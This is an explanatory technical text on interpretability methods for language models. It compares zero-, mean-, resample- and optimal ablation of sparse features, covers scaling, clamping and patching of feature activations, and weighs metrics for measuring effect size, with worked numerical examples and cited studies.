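Researchers used zero-ablation on whole components before they had sparse features. Components only add to the residual stream, so setting a component's output to zero has the same effect as removing it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this to make models smaller. A component that can be zeroed without hurting task performance much can be deleted. If its output is instead replaced with an average, the component can be swapped for a constant vector.

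Setting an attention head's output to zero puts the model in an unfamiliar state. The output is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens the head attends to, with weights that add up to one, so it is almost never zero. Later layers were trained with that output present. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean-ablation "slightly more principled" than zero-ablation because an activation of zero has no special meaning.

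Zero is a meaningful value for a sparse feature because the feature is usually inactive. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens is zero on the other 99%. Its mean is also close to zero. If its activation is 4 whenever it is on, its mean is 0.04, so replacing 4 with the mean is almost the same edit as replacing it with 0. The two edits differ much more for a head whose output along some direction varies between 9 and 11. Replacing that output with its mean of 10 changes x by at most 1, while replacing it with zero changes x by at least 9.

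This defence of zero applies to one feature at a time, but a value that is common overall can be unusual in context. For example, the feature for plural subjects is often off, but it may never be off after "The teachers" while other features that respond to plurals are on. Setting it to zero there would then give the model a combination of feature values that did not occur in training.

Sun and colleagues examined features in Gemma-2-2B that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Most of those active on over 30% of tokens have a partner pointing in nearly the opposite direction, so the two features represent positions along a single line. In one text, one member of such a pair was active in passages about casinos and its partner in passages about looking for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. If the model uses this line to track the current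 topic, zeroing the active feature moves x near the middle, where neither topic is current, which may be a rare state for the model. When Sun and colleagues ablated such directions in their entropy experiment, they set the position along the line to a constant taken from the dictionary's bias.

In other cases, features cancel each other. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance in x lay along one direction, mainly because a few dimensions take very large values. A dictionary can reconstruct this direction with one feature, or with several that point partly along it and whose components perpendicular to it cancel. Suppose two features point along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 5. Their sum is (8, 0). Zeroing the first leaves (4, −3), which changes x's component along the second axis from 0 to −3.

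Delisle and Tan tested whether this kind of imbalance caused the damage. For the 50 most important features in each of four models, they removed only the part of the feature's contribution perpendicular to the dominant direction and left the reconstruction of that direction intact. This reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from zeroing the whole feature. The top-ranked features also depended largely on the dictionary's random starting point. In the five models with the strongest effect, an average of 43.5–48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different starting point, compared with 19–27 of 50 features chosen at random.

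Keeping the error term does not solve this problem, because setting the feature to zero subtracts the same vector, fᵢ vᵢ, from x either way. But adding a penalty on the size of the activations to the training objective raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues already used such a penalty to train their Pythia-70M dictionaries, and the two Gemma-2 models showed no excess of unstable features at the top of the ranking. The agreement circuits are therefore probably less affected by this problem than circuits built from TopK dictionaries on models such as Qwen-2.5-7B.

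The last situation is zeroing many features or components together, as when a researcher keeps only a circuit and ablates the rest. Each feature may often be off, but no input turns them all off at once. Zeroing them together can make a circuit look worse than it is, because the model loses things it needs for any text. It can also make the circuit look better than it is. If the circuit contributes 5.0 to the logit difference and everything else contributes −1.0, the intact model's logit difference is 4.0, and zeroing everything outside the circuit raises it to 5.0.

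*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement value matters for circuits made of model components. When everything outside the circuit was replaced, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 3% with values from other inputs. When a component was removed instead, the choice between zeros, means and values from other inputs changed the result by no more than seven points. A figure for how much a circuit can do alone is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value.

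### Other replacement values

All the alternatives fit one formula. If r is the value that replaces the feature's activation, the edit is

x′ = x + (r − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ

and the methods differ only in r.

| Method | Replacement value r | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | The feature's whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every input |
| Mean-ablation | The feature's average over a reference set | Whatever distinguishes this input from the average |
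| Resample-ablation | The feature's activation on another input, drawn at random | Information about this input, which information about the other input replaces |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average | Information about this input, with the least further damage that a constant allows |

Unlike setting a feature to zero, mean-ablation changes x at every position where the feature is off. If fᵢ(x) = 0, the edit is x′ = x + r vᵢ, where r is the feature's average activation, so the feature turns on slightly. Researchers can compute the average separately for each position, as Marks and colleagues do when they measure faithfulness.

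Suppose the reference set for the running example is half plural and half singular prompts, and feature 1 has an activation of 4 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones. Zero-ablation changes the logit difference by −2.0 on plural prompts and doesn't change it on singular ones. Mean-ablation sets the activation to 2 everywhere, which changes the logit difference by −1.0 on plural prompts and +1.0 on singular ones. Resampling leaves the activation unchanged half of the time and otherwise swaps in the other value, which shifts the logit difference by 2.0. The average squared change is 2.0 for zero-ablation and resampling but 1.0 for mean-ablation, and no other constant gives a smaller average. But an activation of 2 never occurs in this reference set, so in a model that isn't linear, the mean could be the strangest of the three values.

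The reference set also determines which features can matter. If every prompt is Python code, mean-ablation barely changes a feature that means "this is Python", so the circuit can leave it out, just as it can leave out a feature that is equally active on both prompts of a pair. Under zero-ablation, the circuit would need the Python feature. The right method depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the model needs to do the task at all or how it tells one prompt from another.

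Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last method in the table in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model was using, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. The inserted information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the model's activations.

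Two edits can remove the same information about the true input but produce very different losses. For example, a classifier might have two possible inputs and rely on one component to tell them apart. If an edit only erases the component's information and the classifier handles this sensibly, it gives each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the edit instead gives the component its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

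Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should include the effect of deletion and as little of the effect of spoofing as possible, so they search for the least harmful constant. They find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. When everything downstream is linear and the loss is squared distance, the mean is the best constant, as in the example above.

One study tested six ablation methods on the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero-ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean-ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of the four by definition, so only the size of the gap is informative. Removing the information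 a typical component carries about the prompt accounted for at most a ninth of the damage from zeroing it, and the rest came from replacing its output with zero instead of a better constant.

The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a similar prompt with different names, much like the prompt pairs Marks and colleagues use. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean-ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero-ablation.

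The ninefold gap is for heads and MLPs, for which zero is an unusual value, so there is no reason to expect a gap that large for sparse features. One drawback of optimal ablation is that it requires an optimisation for every component or circuit. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the optimised constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task.

Setting units to zero can do less damage than setting them to their means. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated increasing numbers of units in image classifiers and found that zeroing them did significantly less damage than using their means. They do not explain why. These networks used ReLU, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so many units probably output zero often even without ablation. If so, sparse features are more like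 these units than like attention heads in this respect.

Many conclusions hold whether the ablation uses zeros or means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero-ablation to compare the circuits of different tasks, and its conclusions held when it repeated the experiments with means. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) switched from means to zeros, and its method still found smaller circuits than competing methods in one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small. Both papers compare circuits under the same edit, so damage common to all the circuits can partly cancel. A claim that a particular component drives a particular feature involves no such comparison, so the damage doesn't cancel.

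### Zeroing a head to explain a feature

An experiment on attention heads shows how such a claim can fail. A researcher trained a TopK dictionary of about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The experiment tested induction, where the model should predict "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The researcher built 2,000 prompts, each with a random prefix, a pair of tokens, a short gap and the first token of the pair again. With the dictionary inserted, the model gave the right answer about 58% of the time.

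One feature stood out because it was much more active on these prompts than on matched controls. Its strongest activations on ordinary text came at the second occurrence of a word or phrase, as in "Never stop. Never break." To find out which attention head was responsible for it, the researcher ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured how the feature's activation changed:

| Head | Change under zero-ablation | Change under mean-ablation |
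|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero-ablation alone, head 3 looks like the source of the feature. But mean-ablation, which removes the prompt-specific part of the head's output, does not reduce the feature at all.

The two edits differ only by the head's average output, so the 57% drop depends on removing that average. Head 3 may add a roughly constant vector that helps push the feature over its threshold but carries no information about repetition. But the averages came from the same 2,000 prompts, all of which contain a repeated pair. If head 3 writes some signal for "this token is a repeat" on all of them, part of that signal would remain in the average. An average over ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment weakens the claim that head 3 drives the feature but doesn't rule it out. The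 researcher adds that several heads may each contribute a little, or that any one of them may be enough.

The choice of method didn't affect the result for another feature, which seemed to respond to parallel or repeated phrasing. That feature fell by about 30% under both methods when the researcher ablated head 6.

These experiments ablated heads and measured a feature. They are evidence against trusting the zero-ablation of a head, which never outputs zero in normal use, and they don't show that zeroing a sparse feature is equally unreliable. The same study did ablate features as well, to see how much of the model's accuracy on the task depended on them. It zeroed the features with the highest induction scores in groups of increasing size:

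| Features ablated | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 2.6 |
| Top 10 | 4.7 |
| Top 25 | 8.9 |
| Top 50 | 10.1 |

Ablating 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the features with high scores do matter. But their effect is thinly spread, which the figure for the top 50 alone doesn't show. Ablating the top 5 caused only about a quarter of the drop from ablating the top 50, and ablating the second 25 as well as the first added just 1.2 points to the drop. Ablating the most damaging single head lowered accuracy by about 6.6 points. Even with the top 50 features ablated, the model kept most of its accuracy on the task.

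The researcher then trained the dictionary twice more, changing only the random seed. Ablating the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points in the three dictionaries, so the size of the effect varied almost twofold. The individual features did not match across dictionaries, but each dictionary had a feature for second occurrences among its top five.

The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary size, and all its ablations used artificial prompts. The researcher did not try resampling and cautions against relying on the exact effect sizes until someone replicates them.

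## What multiplying a feature's activation tests

Zeroing a feature multiplies its activation by 0, and the same edit works with any factor. Circuit researchers often use negative factors. Ameisen and colleagues found that zeroing features was often too weak to change the model's predictions much, so they multiplied activations by −1 or by more negative numbers. This can reveal an effect that zeroing misses, but it also gives the feature a value it never takes on real text.

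### Scaling, reversing and clamping

A multiplicative intervention replaces fᵢ(x) with M fᵢ(x) and leaves the rest of the decomposition alone, including the error term:

x′ = x + (M − 1) fᵢ(x) vᵢ

For a feature with an activation of 4, this gives:

| M | New activation | Change to x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | +4 vᵢ |
| 1 | 4 | none |
| 0 | 0 | −4 vᵢ |
| −1 | −4 | −8 vᵢ |
| −5 | −20 | −24 vᵢ |

Multiplying a feature's activation by M moves x by a distance proportional to |M − 1|. Reversing the feature (M = −1) therefore moves x twice as far as zeroing it (M = 0), and M = −5 moves x three times as far as M = −1.

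ReLU and similar functions never output a negative number, so no input gives a feature an activation of −4. Setting the activation to −4 may still produce a fairly normal x′ if another feature points the opposite way, as in the pairs that Sun and colleagues found, because the reversal then moves x in that feature's direction. Without such a feature, the reversal may give x a value it never takes on real text.

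If a feature is off, (M − 1) · 0 · vᵢ is zero for every M, so no factor can switch it on. For that, the researcher has to clamp the feature, meaning set it to a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) vᵢ

In the running example, the feature for singular subjects is off after "The teachers". Each unit of its activation lowers the logit difference by 0.6, so clamping it to 4 lowers the difference from 4.0 to 1.6. Zeroing feature 1 as well lowers the difference to −0.4, which means "is" now has the higher logit.

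*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Steering with a California feature that was not in the prompt's attribution graph made it answer "Sacramento" instead. If that feature was off, as one would expect on a prompt about Texas, multiplying its activation would have done nothing. Ameisen and colleagues often clamped inactive features to values well above their typical activations.

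### The factor that changes the answer

Let T be the logit difference before the edit and c the part of it that the feature contributes. If the metric is linear in the activation, then

m(M) = T + (M − 1) c

For feature 1, T = 4.0 and c = 2.0, so m = 2 + 2M. For feature 2, c = 0.2 and m = 3.8 + 0.2M.

| M | Logit difference when scaling feature 1 | Logit difference when scaling feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
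| 2 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| −1 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| −5 | −8.0 | 2.8 |
| −19 | −36.0 | 0.0 |

Setting m(M) to zero gives the factor at which the two answers are equally likely:

M* = 1 − T / c

M* is −1 for feature 1 and −19 for feature 2. Once the factor passes M*, the model prefers the other answer. In a linear model, any feature with a nonzero contribution can change the answer if the factor is extreme enough, so a changed answer means little unless we know which factor produced it. A feature that opposes the answer has a negative c, so the researcher has to amplify it to change the answer. With c = −0.5, for example, M* is 9.

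The formula also explains why zeroing a feature often leaves the answer unchanged. M* is above zero only if c is greater than T, so zeroing a feature changes the answer only if the feature contributes more than the entire logit difference. If several features contribute to the logit difference, none of them may contribute that much. Even if the dictionary is perfect and the model is exactly linear, changing the answer through a feature that supplies a tenth of the logit difference requires multiplying its activation by a factor below −9.

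Confident predictions are harder to change this way. In one experiment by Ameisen and colleagues, the model gave its answer a probability of 99% and the runner-up 0.01%, a logit difference of about 9.2. Reversing a feature subtracts 2c, so the feature would have to contribute more than 4.6 to put the runner-up ahead. Scaling a group of features by the same factor helps because their contributions add up. In the earlier example, features 1 and 2 together contribute 2.2, which gives an M* of about −0.8.

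None of this holds exactly if the metric isn't linear. Take the earlier variant of feature 1, whose contribution rises by 1 per unit up to an activation of 2 and then stays flat. Zeroing it lowers the logit difference by 2.0, so the formula gives M* = −1. If the slope of 1 continues below zero, the two answers' logits are actually equal at M = −0.5. If the contribution is instead zero for all negative activations, the logit difference never falls below 2.0, so no factor changes the answer.

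Normalisation also distorts the result when the factor is large. Suppose the feature has an activation of 4 and the rest of x has a length of 20, at right angles to vᵢ. Setting M = −10 increases the length of x from 20.4 to 44.7. The next normalisation step rescales x to a standard length, which shrinks the rest of x to 46% of the size it would have had without the intervention. A very large factor therefore partly ablates all the other features at that position.

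### Patching a feature that writes to several layers

A feature in an ordinary SAE or transcoder has one direction at one site, so the formula for x′ is enough. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes a different vector to each of several layers, so the researcher must decide which of these vectors to change. Changing only one would test only part of an edge in the attribution graph, because the edge adds up what the feature writes to all the layers before its target.

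Adding the change at every layer while running the model can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature's vectors account for 1.0 unit of output from the MLP in layer 2 and another 1.0 from the MLP in layer 3, and the layer 3 MLP writes its unit only because it reads the unit from layer 2. To zero the feature, we subtract 1.0 at layer 2. The layer 3 MLP then stops writing its unit, but we subtract 1.0 there anyway. The total is now −1.0, when it should be 0.

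Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the output of every MLP and all the attention patterns.
2. Choose the last layer of the patch, ℓ.
3. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns. Up to layer ℓ, replace each MLP's output with the recorded output plus (M − 1) fᵢ times the vector that the feature writes to that layer.
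4. After layer ℓ, let the MLPs compute their outputs as usual.

In the example, the recorded output at layer 3 still contains its unit, so subtracting 1.0 gives the intended 0.

Constrained patching prevents effects from spreading normally inside the patched range. If the patch runs from layer 1 to layer 5, a feature in layer 3 may change because it reads from the altered residual stream. But the MLPs in layers 4 and 5 still produce their recorded outputs plus the patch, so they don't respond to that change. This makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

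An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range and puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. It includes the effects that constrained patching blocks, at least as the transcoder represents them. But each round of encoding and decoding adds error, and the edit is less precise, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking individual edges.

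The choice of ℓ affects the result. For each group of features in their first case study, they chose the ℓ that suppressed the model's answer most, so the effects they report are the largest of several.

Holding the attention patterns fixed also excludes any effect a feature has on where the model attends. This effect may matter little for some behaviours. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case whether it refuses requests. Freezing the attention scores reduced steering performance by only 8.75%, so the vectors acted mainly through the information that attention heads move rather than through where the heads attend. But refusal is only one behaviour, and where the model attends may matter more for the word "National" in the acronym prompt.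 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later developed a way to explain attention patterns with features and add them to attribution graphs.

### Acronyms and addition

The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", shows how much the choice of factor matters. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features with similar roles on this prompt and multiplied the activations of all the features in a group by the same factor, M. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here.

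Reversing the features for "Group" reduced the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". All three contain "DA", as we would expect if the edit removed the reason for the G but not the reasons for the D and the A.

Multiplying the "say _A" group, whose feature promotes an A in the second position, by −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a larger one. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak result at −1 to the group having only one feature, while the corresponding group for D has six, and to its influencing the answer indirectly, through another group that promotes "DA". The results fit a small contribution, like that of feature 2 in the table above, which barely matters at −1 and matters more at −5. However, the result at −5 is weak evidence for the role of "say _A" unless unrelated features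 have less effect at the same strength.

The addition experiment is a better test because the graph predicts a more specific pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In its attribution graph, one pathway computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another pathway estimates the sum at about 92. The two pathways combine to give 95.

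Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. They describe the edit as reversing the features, although their chart labels the factor as −2, which would make the edit 1.5 times as large. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number shut down the whole last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number did the opposite. If the edits had simply damaged the model, we would expect each edit to disrupt both pathways.

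The answers themselves are harder to interpret. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against inferring much from these answers. The graph shows which information a suppressed group supplied, but we can't use it to predict what the model will do without that information.

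The same is true of Lin's Dallas prompt. Negative steering on the "Texas" group changed the answer from "Austin" to "Albany", the capital of New York. The proposed circuit implies that the model would name some other capital, but gives no reason to expect Albany in particular.

### Effects that the method almost guarantees

Some of these results were almost guaranteed. For example, in a chain where feature A activates feature B, B activates C, and C raises a word's logit, the edge from A to B covers only linear paths. Constrained patching changes the vectors that A writes and keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the change travels along the same paths.

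Suppose B's input is 4.0, of which A supplies 3.0. Multiplying A's activation by −1 changes its contribution to −3.0, which lowers B's input to −2.0 and switches B off. We can calculate this from the graph without running the model. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as nearly forced, and as guaranteed when the patch ends at the layer where B reads its input.

What happens to C tests whether feature B accurately describes the original model's MLP. B itself exists only in the transcoder. When B switches off, we know only that the MLP's input has changed in a certain direction. The MLP might still write what B would have written, because it might use a mechanism that the transcoder imitates only on normal inputs. If C and the word's logit fall as the graph predicts, the MLP did respond roughly as B describes.

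In the acronym experiment, the fall in "say D_" after reversing "Digital" is therefore weak evidence for the circuit, and the later fall in "say DA_" is stronger evidence. The change in the final answer combines direct and indirect effects, because the graph also has direct edges from each group to the answer.

Moving the end of the patch helps separate direct effects from indirect ones. In the graph, the "Analytics" features act mostly through the "say" groups, which start at layer 13. If this is right, a patch should have the largest effect when it ends before layer 13, because extending it further fixes the outputs of the MLPs that would have passed the effect on. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with a factor of −10 and found that patches ending before the "say" features had the largest effect. A direct effect on the answer would not shrink as the patch was extended, so the result supports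 the indirect route.

### Why researchers need large factors

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". They suspect they have to "overcompensate" because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the features play the roles the graph suggests.

The running example shows how this could work. Suppose 1.0 of the error term's 1.8 also represents the plural subject. The model's full representation of the plural then contributes 3.0, but feature 1 carries only 2.0 of it. To have the same effect as removing the whole representation, we need (M − 1) · 2.0 = −3.0, so M = −0.5. In general, if a feature or group carries a share s of a mechanism, the factor that imitates removing all of it is

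M = 1 − 1/s

Multiplying a feature's activation by −1 makes up for the feature capturing only half of the mechanism, and multiplying it by −5 makes up for capturing only a sixth. Reconstruction error is one plausible source of the missing part. Averaged over layers, the normalised error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest dictionary and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Another source is the limited range of layers the patch covers. If a feature writes equally to ten layers and the patch covers four, setting the feature to zero removes only 40% of what it writes, and M would have to be −1.5 to make up for the rest. In practice the gap may be smaller, because the MLPs after the patch can respond to the change and write less.

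This calculation assumes that the missing part affects the model in the same way as the part we have. If the missing part acts through different later features, multiplying feature 1's activation cannot replace it, whatever factor we use.

The less favourable explanation is that a large factor works because it pushes the model into states it normally never enters. The effect would then be real, but we would learn little from it about what the feature does at its usual activation. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradients also predicted the effects of very large edits poorly.

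Large edits can also have unintended effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, notes that the same edit can work inconsistently across contexts and disturb unrelated features, and proposes forecasting these problems from statistics collected before steering. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering A Case Study in Mitigating Social Biases* plots the results of steering at strengths from −5 to 5. Steering with a feature for neutrality and impartiality reduced the model's bias overall, but also lowered its accuracy on BBQ, a question-based test of social bias.

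Both explanations can be true of the same experiment, but they predict different results when the researcher finds more of the mechanism. If large factors mostly compensate for missing parts, then a smaller factor should be enough once those parts are added to the group, and eventually a factor of zero should be.

### Zeroing and amplifying whole groups

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, got large effects just by zeroing groups of features that span many layers. They ran Gemma-2-2B with a residual-stream SAE at each layer and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. After removing features active on more than 1% of tokens, they were left with separate groups, some for concepts such as China and others for relations such as "capital city".

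Before any intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability on a prompt about China's capital. Zeroing the China group made the model favor other capitals, with "Madrid" first at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". When the capital group was zeroed instead, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", at 6% to 12% each.

Deng and colleagues then replaced one idea with another, such as China with Nigeria, by zeroing a group of features from the prompt and amplifying a group from elsewhere. Multiplying wouldn't work here, because the Nigeria features are presumably off in a question about China, and multiplying zero gives zero. So for each feature they wanted to amplify, they added a fraction α of the highest activation they had recorded for it, which works whether or not the feature is on. An edit succeeded if the model gave the answer that fits the new combination, such as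 "Abuja" after the switch to Nigeria.

| What the edit replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

They collected the groups from prompts with worked examples and tested them on direct questions, so the country groups did not depend on one style of prompt. They tuned the steering strength α, so the success rates might be lower at other values.

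Amplifying a group can also expose a wrong label. When Deng and colleagues tried to replace "break" and "hide" with "sink" in questions about the past tense, the model answered "sought" and "slid" instead of "sank". They suggest that the "sink" group may represent words that begin with S. Zeroing that group might well have damaged answers about "sink", which would have seemed to confirm the label.

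These results fit the idea that zeroing is enough once a group covers most of a mechanism. But the comparison with Ameisen and colleagues is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output after each edit, which drops the error terms. If those terms carried some information about China, dropping them removed that information along with the group, which makes zeroing look more effective than it would with the error terms left in.

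### What a full curve adds

Researchers can learn more by trying many values of M than by reporting one. The three invented curves below all start at a logit difference of 4.0 and all reach zero when M = −1:

| M | Steady | Late drop | Damage in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| −1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A researcher who tested only M = −1 would report the same result for all three. In the steady curve, the logit difference rises as we strengthen the feature and falls as we weaken it, as we would expect if the feature supports the answer. With the late drop, removing the feature does not lower the logit difference, which falls only when the activation goes negative. That could mean the feature is irrelevant at normal activations, or that something else in the model compensates for its removal. In the last column, the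 logit difference falls whether we strengthen or weaken the feature, so the drop seems to come from disturbing x rather than from losing what the feature represents.

The curve also connects the different estimates of a feature's effect. By the chain rule, its slope is

dm/dM = fᵢ(x) · ∂m/∂fᵢ

The slope at M = 1 is the attribution-patching estimate for zeroing the feature, with the sign reversed. Integrated gradients averages the slope from M = 0 to M = 1, and zero-ablation measures the actual change between those two points. If the three disagree, the curve bends somewhere between those points.

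Plotting a second measurement on the same axis, as Anthropic did with accuracy, helps show where an edit starts to cause general damage. If the model's answer changes at M = −2 and its performance on unrelated questions holds up until M = −8, the edit is fairly specific between those values. If both change at M = −8, we can't tell whether the feature was responsible for the answer or the model was failing in general.

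The part of the curve between 0 and 1 is the most relevant to how the model normally works. Multiplying by these factors keeps the activation between zero and its value on the actual prompt, so at least the feature itself stays within its usual range. Researchers use larger factors because the effects in this range are often small.

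## How to read the size of an effect

Zeroing feature 1 in the running example halves the logit difference, from 4.0 to 2.0. If we count only the options "are" and "is", the probability of "are" falls by about a tenth, from 0.98 to 0.88. Accuracy doesn't fall, because "are" still has the higher logit. The effect of the same edit can look large, modest or nonexistent depending on the unit. Even in a fixed unit, a drop of 2.0 means little until we know what other edits do to the same model.

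### Choosing a unit

With two options, a logit difference of m gives the first option a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). This curve is steep near m = 0 and nearly flat far from it. The table shows what happens when an edit takes 2.0 off the logit difference at four starting points:

| Logit difference | Probability of "are" | Fall (percentage points) | Preferred answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
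| 8 → 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | 0.2 | "are" both times | 0.001 |
| 4 → 2 | 98.2% → 88.1% | 10.1 | "are" both times | 0.07 |
| 1 → −1 | 73.1% → 26.9% | 46.2 | changes to "is" | 0.46 |
| −4 → −6 | 1.8% → 0.2% | 1.6 | "is" both times | 0.02 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), between the probabilities before the edit (p) and after it (q). It is zero if they are the same. The table sums over only two options, but researchers normally sum over the whole vocabulary.

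In the first row, the model is so confident that a feature supplying a quarter of the logit difference seems irrelevant on every other measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They consider the logit difference the more natural unit because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily add 1 to a logit difference but not 20 percentage points to a probability.

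The logit difference has weaknesses too. A fall from 4.0 to 2.0 could mean that "are" lost 2.0 or that "is" gained 2.0, so it's worth reporting both logits. General damage also pulls the logit difference towards zero, because a broken model can give every token a similar logit. If the edit makes "were" the most likely word, the logit difference between "are" and "is" may not change. Probabilities help with this last problem. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) recommends them for seeing how the answers rank against the rest of the vocabulary, and for comparing models whose logits have different scales.

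Measuring an effect by the change in probability can hide it when the probability starts near zero, as well as near one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored one head's original output at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. On the changed prompt, the original answer, "Mary", had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and detection required a fall of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. Measuring the logit difference instead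 detected both heads.

The unit can also change where a behaviour seems to happen. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The effects at the last token of the subject were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference.

Accuracy changes only when the preferred answer changes, so five features that each contribute 0.8 to a logit difference of 4.0 all appear to do nothing when we zero them one at a time. On a prompt with a logit difference of 0.5, zeroing a feature that contributes 0.6 changes the answer, so that feature appears entirely responsible for it. This makes accuracy a poor tool for finding features, though it's reasonable for checking whether a model can still do a task. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the share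 of predictions that change and the fraction of the logit difference that an edit removes, and prefers the fraction. For feature 1, that fraction is 50%. The fraction becomes unstable when the starting logit difference is small, since a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 is a loss of 200%.

KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious pair of answers to compare, or when the researcher wants to include every side effect. It's never negative, so it can't show whether an edit helped or hurt, and it includes changes to words that have nothing to do with the task. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, because this takes almost no extra computation once the model has run. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

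### The whole site as a yardstick

One useful comparison is between a feature's effect and the effect of ablating everything at its site, including the error term. In the running example, the site contributes the full 4.0, so feature 1 accounts for half. If an MLP's entire output contributes only 0.3, a feature in that output with an effect of 0.25 is small next to 4.0 but accounts for most of the MLP's contribution to the task. As with attention heads, replacing the whole activation with an average or a value from another prompt is usually better than zeroing it.

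It is a warning sign if zeroing one feature worsens the metric by 2.0 but ablating the whole site worsens it by only 0.3. Something else at the site probably cancels most of the feature's contribution in normal use.

### Random features as a control

Almost any edit does some harm, so we also need to measure the effect of removing features that have no special connection to the task. These control features should be active about as often and as strongly as the ones under test, because otherwise the control may remove almost nothing.

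*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used such a control to study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt. It tested Gemma-2-2B with three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on four tasks:

- copying, where a sequence of random words reappears and the model must give the word that followed it the first time;
- labelling, where the prompt pairs certain words with a label and the model must give the label when those words reappear;
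- rule completion with invented words, as in "Every storpist is a", where the prompt has established that the answer is "stopin";
- translation of single words after a few examples.

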